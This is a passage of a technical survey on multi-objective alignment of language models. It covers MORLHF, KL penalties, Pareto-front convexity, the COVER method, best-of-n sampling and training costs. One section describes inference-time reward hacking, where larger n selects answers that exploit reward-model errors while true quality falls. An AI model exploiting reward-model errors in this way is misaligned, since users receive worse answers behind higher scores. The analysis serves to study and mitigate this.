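Suppose a new method always gives response C. It averages 0.7 on both objectives, so it dominates the exact equal-weight MORLHF solution, which averages 0.58. But its KL divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats, compared with 0.11 for the exact solution. After the KL penalty, the new method scores 0.38 and the exact solution scores 0.56. A developer who wanted a model further from the reference could have lowered β. At β = 0.05, the exact solution averages 0.69 on both objectives, with a KL divergence of 1.27 nats.

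The exact solution has the highest weighted reward of any model with the same KL divergence or less, because a model with a higher reward within that limit would also score higher on the penalised objective. If a MORLHF baseline scores lower than another model, its training must have stopped before reaching the exact solution, it must be closer to the reference model than the other model is, or the test must have differed from its training objective. For example, the test might use another reward model, new prompts, or a weighting for which no baseline was trained.

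Zhou and colleagues' experiments contain likely examples of the first two. MODPO and MORLHF have the same exact solution, so any gap between them on the training objective comes from how well each was optimised. For a fair comparison, they treated low KL divergence as an additional objective and plotted it against each reward. At β = 0.5 on the safety task, MODPO achieved clearly higher reward than MORLHF, but with somewhat higher KL divergence. On question answering, it achieved higher reward at a similar KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the relevance and factuality rewards, which take only a few discrete values, added noise to MORLHF's updates.

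### Whether weighted sums miss part of the front

A common objection to linear scalarisation is that no choice of weights can reach some of the best compromises, however well training goes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. On a plot of two rewards, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum moves this line outwards to the last achievable point it touches, which is never inside a dent in the front.

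If C's rewards in the example were (0.4, 0.4), neither A nor B would dominate C, because each of them scores 0 on one objective. But C would score 0.4 under any weighting, while the better of A and B would score at least 0.5. If a model had to commit to one response, C would therefore be on the front, but no weighting would make C the best choice.

But a language model can vary its response, and one that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats C. C is therefore not on the front of average rewards, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

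Any two models π₁ and π₂ can be mixed into a third that gives each response y with probability α · π₁(y|x) + (1 − α) · π₂(y|x). The third model's average rewards lie on the straight line between those of π₁ and π₂, and varying α from 0 to 1 covers the whole line. The set of achievable average rewards is therefore convex, so its front has no dents.

This argument is short because a whole response can count as a single choice. It is harder to make when a policy acts in a series of states, because mixing two policies' action probabilities separately in each state is not the same as picking one policy at the start and keeping to it. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the achievable set in such problems is still convex as long as policies can randomise, so every Pareto-optimal policy is the best one for some weighting. For more than a decade before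 that, researchers had believed the set could have an irregular shape.

The result depends on allowing randomised policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which linear scalarisation misses Pareto-optimal policies because the policies have to be deterministic. This could matter for a language model if the evaluation always picks the most likely token. Training optimises average rewards over sampled responses, and non-convex regions of the Pareto front may reappear once sampling stops.

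### Finding the right weighting

The convexity result guarantees that a suitable weighting exists, but it can be hard to find. In the original example, with C at (0.7, 0.7) and no KL penalty, the best model always gives A if the first weight is above 0.7, always gives B if it is below 0.3, and always gives C in between. A developer who wants the halfway point between A and C, with average rewards of (0.85, 0.35), needs a first weight of exactly 0.7. At that weighting, every mixture of A and C has the same weighted sum, so training could end at any of them.

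Lu, Herman and Yu show that with plain linear scalarisation, nearly every weighting leads to a corner of the front. They address this by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, such as a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Each weighting then has exactly one best outcome, and a small change in the weights changes that outcome only slightly.

MORLHF already contains such a term in its KL penalty. The negative of the KL divergence is the model's entropy plus a part that is linear in the model's probabilities, so the penalty smooths the front in the same way. This is why the weighting (0.75, 0.25) gave a mixture of responses in the table above. Without the penalty, it would have given only A.

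The smoothing lowers the average score on each objective. At β = 0.2 the equal-weight solution averages 0.58, while a model that always gives C averages 0.7. Lu, Herman and Yu found a similar trade-off when they trained a simulated hopping robot. A larger entropy bonus made training faster and steadier, but the largest one they tried lowered the final performance.

The convexity argument also applies to trade-offs that include the KL divergence. Every Pareto-optimal combination of average rewards and closeness to the reference model is the exact solution for some w and β, if β can be zero. A developer who varies the weights but keeps β fixed therefore explores only part of what MORLHF can achieve.

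### Limited models and imperfect training

The convexity argument assumes that a model can represent any mixture of two others, but a neural network of fixed size may have no parameter setting that behaves like the mixture. This is more likely if the developer trains only a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest.

Even if good parameters exist, training may not find them. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that gradient methods are generally designed to find a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once. All Pareto-optimal models satisfy this condition, but so do some worse ones.

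Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights are especially inadequate for language models because the relationship between a model's parameters and its rewards is highly non-convex. This is a good reason to expect training to go wrong, but it does not make the Pareto front non-convex. The front's shape depends on which average rewards are achievable, not on how hard it is to find the parameters that achieve them.

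Their experiments fit the explanation that training falls short. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, and compared three fixed weightings with a method that adjusts the weights during training. The method gives more weight to objectives whose gradients are still large and point in the same direction as those of the other objectives. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, this method averaged 80.2% accuracy, 1,202 tokens and a clarity score of 0.868 over its empirical front. The best averages from the fixed weightings were 76.4%, 1,336 tokens and 0.850.

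Lu, Wang and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the rewards for this experiment. Without it, the exact solution for any set of positive weights is Pareto optimal, so no other method could improve on it in every objective. The fixed-weight runs must have stopped short of their exact solutions or generalised less well from the training rewards to the test results. In either case, the adjustable weights helped the model train better, but the result is not evidence that they reached a trade-off that fixed weights could not.

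### When one objective falls as the total rises

Lu and Jiang studied a common failure in such runs, which they call cross-objective interference. They define this as one objective improving while another falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range during training, and by more than the usual noise.

The covariance check in the previous section comes from their covariance law, which describes when an objective will start to fall. Consider a small training step that multiplies each response's probability by exp(η · s) and rescales, where s is the response's combined score and η is a small number. The average of reward m then changes by approximately

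η · Cov( r_m, s )

where the covariance is over responses that the current model gives to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The step makes high-scoring responses more common, so reward m rises if those responses also tend to do well on m, and falls if they tend to do badly.

With a linear weighting, reward m's covariance with the combined score is the weighted sum of its covariances with each reward, including itself. In the A, B, C example, each reward has a variance of 0.206 under the reference model, and the covariance between the two rewards is −0.194. At equal weights, each objective's covariance with the combined score is therefore 0.5 × 0.206 − 0.5 × 0.194, or about 0.006, so both objectives improve slowly. If the first weight rises to 0.52, the second objective's covariance drops to about −0.002 and that objective begins to decline.

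The law applies to one step at a time, and an objective that falls at first can rise later as the model changes. With weights of 0.52 and 0.48, the second objective starts at 0.54, falls, and then rises to 0.55 in the exact solution.

Lu and Jiang compared nine algorithms and also tested their own, COVER. Five of the nine work on the rewards: linear weighting, a Lagrangian method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, PAMA, and the dynamic weighting from Lu, Wang and colleagues. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, use each objective's gradient to balance the updates. On the mathematics problems, the three pass-or-fail rewards were for a correct answer, a clear layout, and a response shorter than the average so far in training.

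The results depended heavily on the model. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs (ten methods on each of three models). Of those, 18 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was the linear-weighting run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. Repeating the runs with GRPO produced a similar pattern. Among five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell on all but Qwen3-8B-Base, where it rose from 31% to 80% as the responses became shorter.

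General instability in reinforcement learning explains only part of the decline. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base finished at 53.5% when Lu and Jiang trained it on accuracy alone, and at 35.9% when they trained it on all three rewards with equal weights.

The model trained on all three rewards scored 0.36 for accuracy, 0.99 for clarity and 0.97 for conciseness, a total of 2.32. The model trained on accuracy alone scored 0.54, 0.89 and 0.60, a total of 2.03. With equal weights, a point of conciseness counts as much as a point of accuracy, so the first model did better on the reward it was trained on. Its lower accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the training failed. A developer who thinks too much accuracy was lost should change the weights.

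An instruction-following task gives stronger evidence of poor optimisation. Lu and Jiang rewarded obeying constraints, conciseness and helpfulness, and measured helpfulness by counting words up to a limit of 150. A run with equal weights had scores that added up to 2.31. A run with 55% of the weight on helpfulness, 25% on constraints and 20% on conciseness scored 2.56 on the same unweighted total. If both runs had reached their exact solutions, the second could have beaten the first on equal weights only by having a larger KL divergence. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the conciseness score compares responses with the average length in their own run. Still, a developer who has several runs can check for poor optimisation without further training, by scoring every model on every weighting and seeing whether each model scores highest on the weighting it was trained with.

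### What COVER changes

COVER starts from linear weighting. After each batch, it measures the covariance between each reward and the advantages used in the update. If the running average of an objective's covariance is below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight. It never lowers a weight directly, but raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, linear weighting finished at 35.8% accuracy over three runs, after falling 14.9 points from its peak. COVER with its highest target finished at 43.5%, after falling 10.1 points. With low targets, COVER did no better than linear weighting.

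The gain came as accuracy's share of the total weight rose from 33% to 74% by the end of training. Responses were also longer, at 189 tokens compared with 116 under linear weighting. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER preserves accuracy but makes responses less concise, and that it does not improve every objective. The natural comparison is a linear run that puts more weight on accuracy from the start. They ran a similar test on the instruction-following task, fixing the weights at COVER's averages. Adjusting the weights during training was not better overall than fixing them this way. COVER scored higher on constraints (0.714 against 0.676) but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

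COVER also needs tuning and cannot stop a sudden collapse. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 gave a final accuracy of 44.9%, compared with 29.9% for linear weighting, but a target of 0.20 gave 27.6%. On a summarisation task, the summaries shrank to about four tokens, and their score for covering the reference summary fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with either method.

It is still unclear why Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 behave so differently. Lu and Jiang derive sufficient conditions for training on the combined score to converge. The guarantee can fail if a model gives the best response too little probability, or if the updates from different tokens cancel out, and they suggest that training may stall in those cases. Some quantities in the proof take too much computation to calculate for a modern language model, so they could not check whether this explains the difference between the two families.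 The difference matters when linear weighting is used as a baseline, because whether a new method appears to help can depend on the choice of model. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, linear weighting showed no interference, and COVER only matched its accuracy of 62%.

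## Sampling several answers and keeping the best under weighted rewards

To run best-of-n sampling with several objectives, the developer takes four steps for each prompt:

1. Draw n responses independently from the reference model.
2. Score every response with every reward model, rescaling the scores with the same constants as in MORLHF.
3. Calculate each response's weighted sum, r_w(x, y).
4. Return the response with the highest sum, choosing at random if there is a tie.

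The method needs samples from the model, but not its parameters or the probabilities of its responses. It therefore works with a model that a developer can only query over the internet, whereas MORLHF does not. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt another company's model for an in-car assistant.

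### One pool for every weighting

Only steps 3 and 4 depend on the weighting, so the developer can draw and score one pool of responses and reuse it for every weighting. For example, the pool for a prompt might be A, A, B and C, where A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.7, 0.7), as in the previous section. At equal weights, C wins with 0.7. With a weight of 0.75 on the first objective, A wins with 0.75 to C's 0.70. With a weight of 0.8 on the second objective, B wins with 0.8. Trying 11 weightings requires 44 weighted sums, but only four responses and eight reward scores.

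Reusing the same pool of responses for every weighting does not bias the results. The pool is n independent draws from the reference model, so for any given weighting, the chosen response has the same distribution as it would with a fresh pool. However, the results for different weightings are correlated. If a pool contains no good compromise between the objectives, all the middle weightings do worse, so an evaluation needs enough prompts for this to average out.

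A large pool of responses can also be used to estimate best-of-n results for every smaller n. Schweisthal and colleagues average over all subsets of size n in the pool, which only requires sorting the pool. If M responses are sorted from worst to best, the kth response is the best in (k−1 choose n−1) of the (M choose n) subsets. With M = 4 and n = 2, for example, the four responses are the best in 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the six pairs, so the best-of-2 estimate is an average of their rewards with weights of 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A pool of 128 scored responses per prompt is enough to draw a front for any weighting and any n up to 128.

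Best-of-n picks one response from each pool, so the front for an individual prompt can have non-convex regions even when the front of average rewards has none. If C scored (0.4, 0.4), no weighting would select it from a pool that also contained A and B, although a user who wants every answer to be balanced would prefer it. A max-min rule would pick C from the same pool.

### Three procedures called rejection sampling

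Many papers, including *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), call best-of-n "rejection sampling". Two training procedures share the name, and a reader who confuses either one with best-of-n will misjudge what a paper compared.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses best-of-n to produce training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) build on it in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* with a method called directional preference alignment. They draw random prompts and random weights, write the weights into the prompts, sample n responses to each prompt from the current model and keep the one with the highest weighted reward. They then fine-tune the model on the responses they kept, and repeat with the new model. Users of the finished model put their weights in the prompt, and the model needs to generate only one answer. Unlike ordinary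 weights, these specify a direction, so their squares sum to one and they can be negative. A user who wants helpful but short answers could set weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity.

In Rewards-in-Context, Yang and colleagues use "multi-objective rejection sampling" to filter training data without weighting the rewards. They set a threshold for each reward, such as its 0.7-quantile, which 70% of samples do not exceed. They keep every sample that exceeds at least one threshold. With 0.7-quantile thresholds, they would keep 51% of samples if there were two independent rewards and 66% if there were three. A response that scores very high on helpfulness and very low on harmlessness passes this filter. This matters little in Rewards-in-Context because the training prompts state both scores.

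| Procedure | Rule for keeping a response | Use of the kept responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | highest weighted sum of n | the user's answer |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | highest weighted sum of n | training data |
| Threshold filtering | above the threshold on at least one reward | training data |

### Best-of-4 beside the trained model

In the A, B, C example, the reference model produces A and B with probability 0.4 each and C with probability 0.2. At equal weights C has the highest weighted sum, so best-of-4 returns C whenever it appears among the four draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. Otherwise A and B tie, so best-of-4 returns each with overall probability 0.20. The average reward on each objective is 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.59, or about 0.62.

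| Weighting | Method | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average rewards | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | MORLHF, β = 0.2 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.11 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Best-of-4 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.59 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.36 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | MORLHF, β = 0.2 | 0.68, 0.06, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.24 | 0.32 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | Best-of-4 | 0.87, 0.03, 0.10 | 0.94, 0.10 | 0.54 |

On a plot of average rewards, best-of-4 beats the exact MORLHF solution at equal weights, but only because it moves more than three times as far from the reference model. If β were lowered to about 0.114, MORLHF would give exactly the same probabilities as best-of-4. They can match because the weighted sum takes only two distinct values at equal weights, so either method can change only how often it returns C.

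With weights (0.75, 0.25), the weighted rewards take three distinct values. Best-of-4 reaches a weighted reward of 0.732, slightly below the 0.739 of the exact MORLHF solution with the same KL divergence. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses. C scores 0.70, almost as much as A's 0.75, but best-of-4 discards C whenever A is in the pool. B scores only 0.25, but best-of-4 still returns it 3% of the time, when all four draws are B. MORLHF also uses the size of the differences, so it gives C more probability than best-of-4 does and B almost none.

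Because best-of-n uses only the ranking, it also gives the same results for any two weightings that rank the responses in the same order. A ranks above C and C above B at both (0.75, 0.25) and (1, 0), so best-of-4 gives the same results for both, while MORLHF gives different ones. Real prompts have far more possible responses, so the ranking usually changes more gradually with the weights.

### How far best-of-n moves from the reference model

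The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is

log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the KL formula by replacing each response's score with its percentile u, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If no two responses tie and no single response has a noticeable probability, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the best draw has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by this density. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the responses that best-of-n returns. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

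The formula does not depend on the rewards or the weights, so under these conditions every weighting has the same KL divergence. By contrast, the KL divergence of models trained at a fixed β can vary a great deal with the weighting.

| n | KL divergence from the formula, in nats | Highest possible win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
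| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

The last column comes from a bound of n/(n + 1) that *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves for the win rate under the score used for selection. A fresh response from the reference model beats the best of n others only if it is the best of all n + 1, which has probability 1/(n + 1).

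Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is generally only an upper bound for n above 1. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing. In the A, B, C example, the formula gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, but the true value at equal weights is 0.36. Part of the gap comes from the tie between A and B. If A scored slightly higher than B, the true value would be 0.55.

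The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. At n = 64, the error is below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about one in 800,000. Long answers usually meet that condition, but a stock refusal may not. If the highest-scoring response to a dangerous request is a refusal that the reference model gives word for word 10% of the time, the KL divergence of best-of-64 on that prompt is at most 2.29 nats. The formula also overstates the KL divergence if the score takes only a few values, as with pass-or-fail rewards, because best-of-n does not favour any response over others with the same score.

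For these cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability of the returned response, written ε. The estimate is close to the usual formula when nε is small and to log(1/ε) when nε is large. They conjecture that its average is never below the true KL divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

### Choosing n to match a trained model

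Average rewards tend to rise as a method moves away from the reference model, so the result of comparing best-of-n with a trained model depends on n. In their MODPO experiments, Zhou and colleagues matched KL divergence by choosing n so that log n − (n − 1)/n equalled the average KL divergence of the MODPO models on the front. With β = 0.5, this gave n = 64 after rounding to the nearest power of two, so the models' average KL divergence must have been roughly 3 nats.

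With β = 0.1, the MODPO models had moved so far from the reference model that the formula gave an impractically large n. Zhou and colleagues used 128 instead, the largest number they could manage. The required n is so large because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so each doubling adds about 0.69 nats. Matching a trained model at 10 nats would take about 60,000 responses to every prompt.

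The comparison at β = 0.1 therefore does not match the methods on KL divergence from the reference model. Best-of-128 has a KL divergence of at most 3.86 nats, and the MODPO models could score higher simply because they moved further from the reference model. The comparison still shows which method gives more reward with the compute the researchers could use, but not which gives more reward at a given KL divergence.

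Even at β = 0.5, the match is approximate. The formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, so the matched n can be too small but not too large, apart from rounding. The prompts in this experiment were attempts to provoke harmful answers, where repeated refusals are plausible, so best-of-64 may have been somewhat closer to the reference model than the MODPO models were. Zhou and colleagues also used one n for the whole front. If some MODPO models were above the average KL divergence and others below it, the baseline was too weak at some weightings and too strong at others.

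### When one reward model both selects and evaluates

Best-of-n has an unfair advantage if the researchers evaluate it with the same reward models that picked its answers. The proof is short. Take any prompt and any n draws y₁, …, yₙ, and suppose some other rule picks response y_j from them. Whatever the rule,

r_w(x, y_j) ≤ max( r_w(x, y₁), …, r_w(x, yₙ) )

and the right-hand side is the score of the response that best-of-n returns. The inequality holds for every prompt and every set of draws, so it also holds on average. No other way of choosing among the same draws can have a higher average weighted reward. Xu and colleagues state this for rules that select with a different reward model, and the same argument covers choosing by hand, by a vote or at random.

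If all the weights are positive, therefore, no such rule can dominate best-of-n on a plot of the separate rewards. A rule that was at least as good on every objective and better on one would have a higher weighted sum than best-of-n, which is impossible. Losing to best-of-n in this kind of test is not evidence that a new selection method is weak, because it could not have won.

The proof does not cover trained models, which can give responses that n draws from the reference model would rarely include. At β = 0.05, the exact MORLHF solution in the A, B, C example averages 0.69 on both objectives, against 0.62 for best-of-4. But in practice best-of-n still has an advantage over a trained model, because it uses the reward models on the test prompts and benefits from any errors they make there. A trained model learns from the reward models on training prompts and has to generalise to the test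 prompts.

In their question-answering experiment, Zhou and colleagues used the same reward models for selection and evaluation because they had no ground-truth rewards and considered evaluation by GPT models too costly. Best-of-n then scored far above every other method. They called it an "unfair oracle" and reported its results in an appendix instead of the main comparison.

That was reasonable, but the other methods in the experiment were not independent of the evaluation either. The MORLHF runs trained on the same relevance, factuality and completeness models that later graded them, though only best-of-n could use the grader on each test question before answering. The best-of-n result still shows how high the reference model's own responses can score. If a trained model falls well short of that score, the reference model could already produce higher-scoring answers, and training failed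 to make them common enough.

In the safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem. They took two existing reward models as the ground truth, used them to relabel 10,000 examples, and trained new reward models on the relabelled data. They then selected the best-of-n answers with the new models and evaluated them with the original ones. An answer that exploited an error in a new model would get no credit for it unless the original model had the same error.

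### When more samples make the answers worse

Increasing n never lowers the average score that the selecting reward model gives the chosen answer, because adding draws cannot lower the maximum, but it can reduce the quality that the reward model is meant to measure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking at answer time as occurring when, beyond some threshold, the true reward drops below its value at the threshold while the reward model's score and the KL divergence keep rising.

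Suppose that, because of an error in the reward model, one response in 1,000 gets the highest score even though people would consider it terrible. The chance of returning such a response is 0.4% for best-of-4, 6% for best-of-64, 12% for best-of-128 and 63% for best-of-1,000. The benefit of further draws shrinks as n grows, and going from 64 to 128 raises the highest possible win rate by less than one percentage point. At some n, the growing risk of returning a terrible response outweighs the remaining benefit of more draws.

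Schweisthal and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They drew 512 responses to each of 1,319 test problems from three language models and selected among them with a general-purpose reward model. As n increased, accuracy peaked and then declined, but the score of the selected responses kept rising, so choosing n by score alone would have led to the largest n.

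*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the damage can keep growing with n. In the cases it constructs, best-of-n falls short of a better model's expected reward by at least about 0.17·ε·√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on responses from the reference model. The construction relies on a response that is rare enough to have little effect on the average error but, with a probability of at least 3/n per draw, appears among n draws more than 95% of the time.

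With several objectives, the best n can depend on the weighting. If the helpfulness model is easier to exploit than the harmlessness model, accuracy will peak at a smaller n on the helpful end of the front than on the harmless end. A baseline that uses the same n for every weighting may be over-optimised at one end and under-optimised at the other.

### How close best-of-n comes to the best possible result

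If the selecting score is reliable, best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence. Its win rate is 80.0% at n = 4 when no responses tie or repeat. The exact solution of the RLHF problem, with the chance of winning as the reward, has a win rate of 80.4% at the same KL divergence. At n = 64 both are 98.46%. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n matched or beat reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. One would expect this from these figures, since training rarely reaches the exact solution.

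Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, ask what happens when the score is flawed. They define the error ε as the share of pairs of reference responses that the reward model puts in the wrong order, with a tie in only one of the two rankings counting as half an error. They then compare best-of-n's true win rate with that of any target model the developer might wish to imitate, and show that best-of-n falls short by at most the sum of two terms, up to a constant factor:

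- n · ε · log(1/ε), which is the cost of the reward model's errors and grows with n;
- the part of the target model's probability that exceeds M times the reference model's, where M = n / log(1/ε). This is the cost of drawing too few samples, and it shrinks as n grows.

The error term grows with n because best-of-n can make any response, including one the reward model misjudges, up to n times as likely. Sriraman and Block also prove that when n is well chosen, no other method that only samples and scores responses can beat best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

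This is compatible with the pessimistic result in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, because that paper measures expected reward rather than win rate. If best-of-n returns a catastrophic answer 6% of the time, its win rate falls by at most 6 percentage points, however bad the answer is. The drop in expected reward has no such limit, and if those answers had a true reward of −100, they would lower it by about 6. Most comparisons of multi-objective methods plot average rewards, so the pessimistic result is more relevant to them.

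The optimality result is also of limited use for choosing n, so developers have to find a good value by experiment. If the reward model has an error rate of 5%, the upper bound on how much its errors can distort the win rate reaches 100% at n = 20 and no longer rules anything out.

Sriraman and Block propose a variant that makes a large n safe. The developer draws n responses and returns one at random from the top n/M, for example one of the top 16 out of 256 when M is 16. In the limit of large n, no response becomes more than M times as likely as it was before selection, so drawing more samples no longer amplifies the errors. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant where a large n is not needed.

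### Choosing n from data, or for each prompt

Developers would normally choose n by running best-of-n at several values and collecting human judgements of the results. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to choose it from existing data, in which each prompt has one response from the reference model and one measured outcome. They weight each recorded response by how much more likely best-of-n is to produce it than the reference model, which is about n·uⁿ⁻¹ for a response at percentile u. They estimate u by drawing more responses from the reference model and finding the fraction that score lower. A response at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 2.9 at n = 4 but only 0.08 at n = 64, while one at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 34 at n = 64.

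For large n, the estimate therefore depends on the few recorded responses near the top of the ranking, which makes it noisy. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise by training a model to predict the outcomes and using the recorded outcomes only to correct its errors. To choose n cautiously, they propose taking the value with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over the reference model, or sampling a single response if no bound is above zero.

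Other methods choose n separately for each prompt, since some prompts need few draws. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw one batch, look at its best response and decide whether to draw a second. If that response is at percentile u, the expected gain in percentile from m more draws is

m/(m + 1) − u + uᵐ⁺¹/(m + 1)

With 16 more draws, the expected gain is 0.34 if u is 0.6 but only 0.016 if u is 0.95. The method draws a second batch if the gain exceeds the penalty for the extra responses and waiting time, and it predicts the waiting time from how long the first batch took.

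Jacobson and colleagues tested the method on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. When waiting time was ignored, it matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer responses. Given the exact percentile of the best response so far, it would have needed 25.0% fewer. Drawing responses one at a time with the same information would have cut the number by nearly half, but the user would have had to wait for each response in turn.

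With several objectives, a developer who adapts n can no longer share one pool of answers between weightings, because the decision to stop sampling depends on the weights. A batch may contain an excellent helpful answer but no good harmless one. If the developer stops because of the score at one weighting and reuses the pool for another, the second result is not a best-of-n result for any fixed n. A fixed n avoids this problem, and sharing the pool will usually save far more than 10% for a baseline that has to cover a whole front.

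## What each baseline costs

MORLHF and best-of-n sampling both need reward models and a reference model. MORLHF then needs a training run for every weighting, while best-of-n needs extra samples for every query. The compute bill for either is roughly

shared costs + W · T + Q · c

where W is the number of weightings, T is the cost of one training run, Q is the number of queries that users send, and c is the cost of answering one. For best-of-n, T is zero and c is about n times as large as for a trained model. Papers usually measure training in GPU hours, so a run that occupies eight graphics processors for two hours costs 16.

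### Reward models and the supervised start

The first expense is collecting human comparisons and training reward models, though researchers often avoid it. Yang and colleagues, for example, downloaded reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. A product team with its own objectives would have to collect comparisons and train a reward model for each one.

Developers can reduce this overhead by training one reward model with several outputs, as Li and colleagues did for their four objectives, so that a single pass over a response gives every score. This helps best-of-n more than MORLHF in the long run, because best-of-n still scores n responses to every query after training.

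The supervised starting model can also require no new training. Zhou and colleagues reused an existing fine-tuned model as the reference model for their safety task, while Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for 20,000 steps before reinforcement learning.

### How the number of weightings grows

A regular grid with steps of 1/k over N objectives contains

(k + N − 1 choose N − 1)

weightings. To see why, cut the total weight into k equal units and lay them in a row. Placing N − 1 dividers among them splits the units between the objectives, so each weighting corresponds to one way of choosing which N − 1 of the k + N − 1 positions hold dividers. With steps of 0.1 and three objectives, k is 10 and there are 12 positions for two dividers, which gives 66 weightings.

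| Step | 2 objectives | 3 objectives | 4 objectives | 5 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 21 | 56 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 66 | 286 | 1,001 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 231 | 1,771 | 10,626 |

Only 126 of the 1,001 weightings for five objectives give every objective some weight, so a developer who will always use all five can skip the other 875. Even 126 training runs is far more than researchers normally attempt.

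Researchers limit the number of training runs by using a coarser grid of weightings or no grid. Zhou and colleagues used steps of one third for three objectives, which needs 10 runs. Yang and colleagues trained MORLHF at only the equal weighting for three objectives, citing the compute it requires, but tested Rewards-in-Context at 13 weightings. Rame and colleagues also trained only the equal weighting in some of their two-objective experiments.

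### What Rewards-in-Context measured

Yang and colleagues reported GPU hours for their assistant task with two rewards. They used V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory, 8-bit quantisation (storing the model's parameters in 8 bits each), and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. Five MORLHF runs took 1,477.1 GPU hours and Rewarded Soups took 622.7. Rewards-in-Context took 54.0 without its online rounds, in which the model generates new training data, and 153.2 with two such rounds.

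Dividing by the number of runs gives about 295 GPU hours for each MORLHF run and 311 for each Rewarded Soups run, although both use the same algorithm and settings. The figures probably differ because each total includes one supervised fine-tuning stage. If that stage took 53 GPU hours and each reinforcement learning run took 285, both totals match exactly. The estimate of 53 is plausible because the first stage of Rewards-in-Context, supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps, took 54.0 GPU hours.

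These estimates give the cost for other numbers of weightings:

| Weightings | MORLHF, GPU hours | Rewarded Soups, GPU hours | Rewards-in-Context, GPU hours | MORLHF relative to Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 338 | 623 | 153 | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 1,477 | 623 | 153 | 9.6 times |
| 11 | 3,186 | 623 | 153 | 20.8 times |

Multiplying 295 by the number of weightings gives nearly the same ratios, 1.9 for one weighting and 21.2 for 11. The paper's headline claim that Rewards-in-Context needs around 10% of MORLHF's GPU hours therefore holds for five weightings. The saving would be a little under half for a developer who wants one weighting, and 95% for 11. For a single weighting, MORLHF uses fewer GPU hours than Rewarded Soups, which still needs two runs.

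With five objectives and steps of 0.1, MORLHF would take about 285,000 GPU hours, or more than 32 years on one GPU, if each run took the same number of GPU hours as before. Rewarded Soups would need five runs, so it would take about as many GPU hours as the five MORLHF runs in the original experiment.

### MODPO's cost per model

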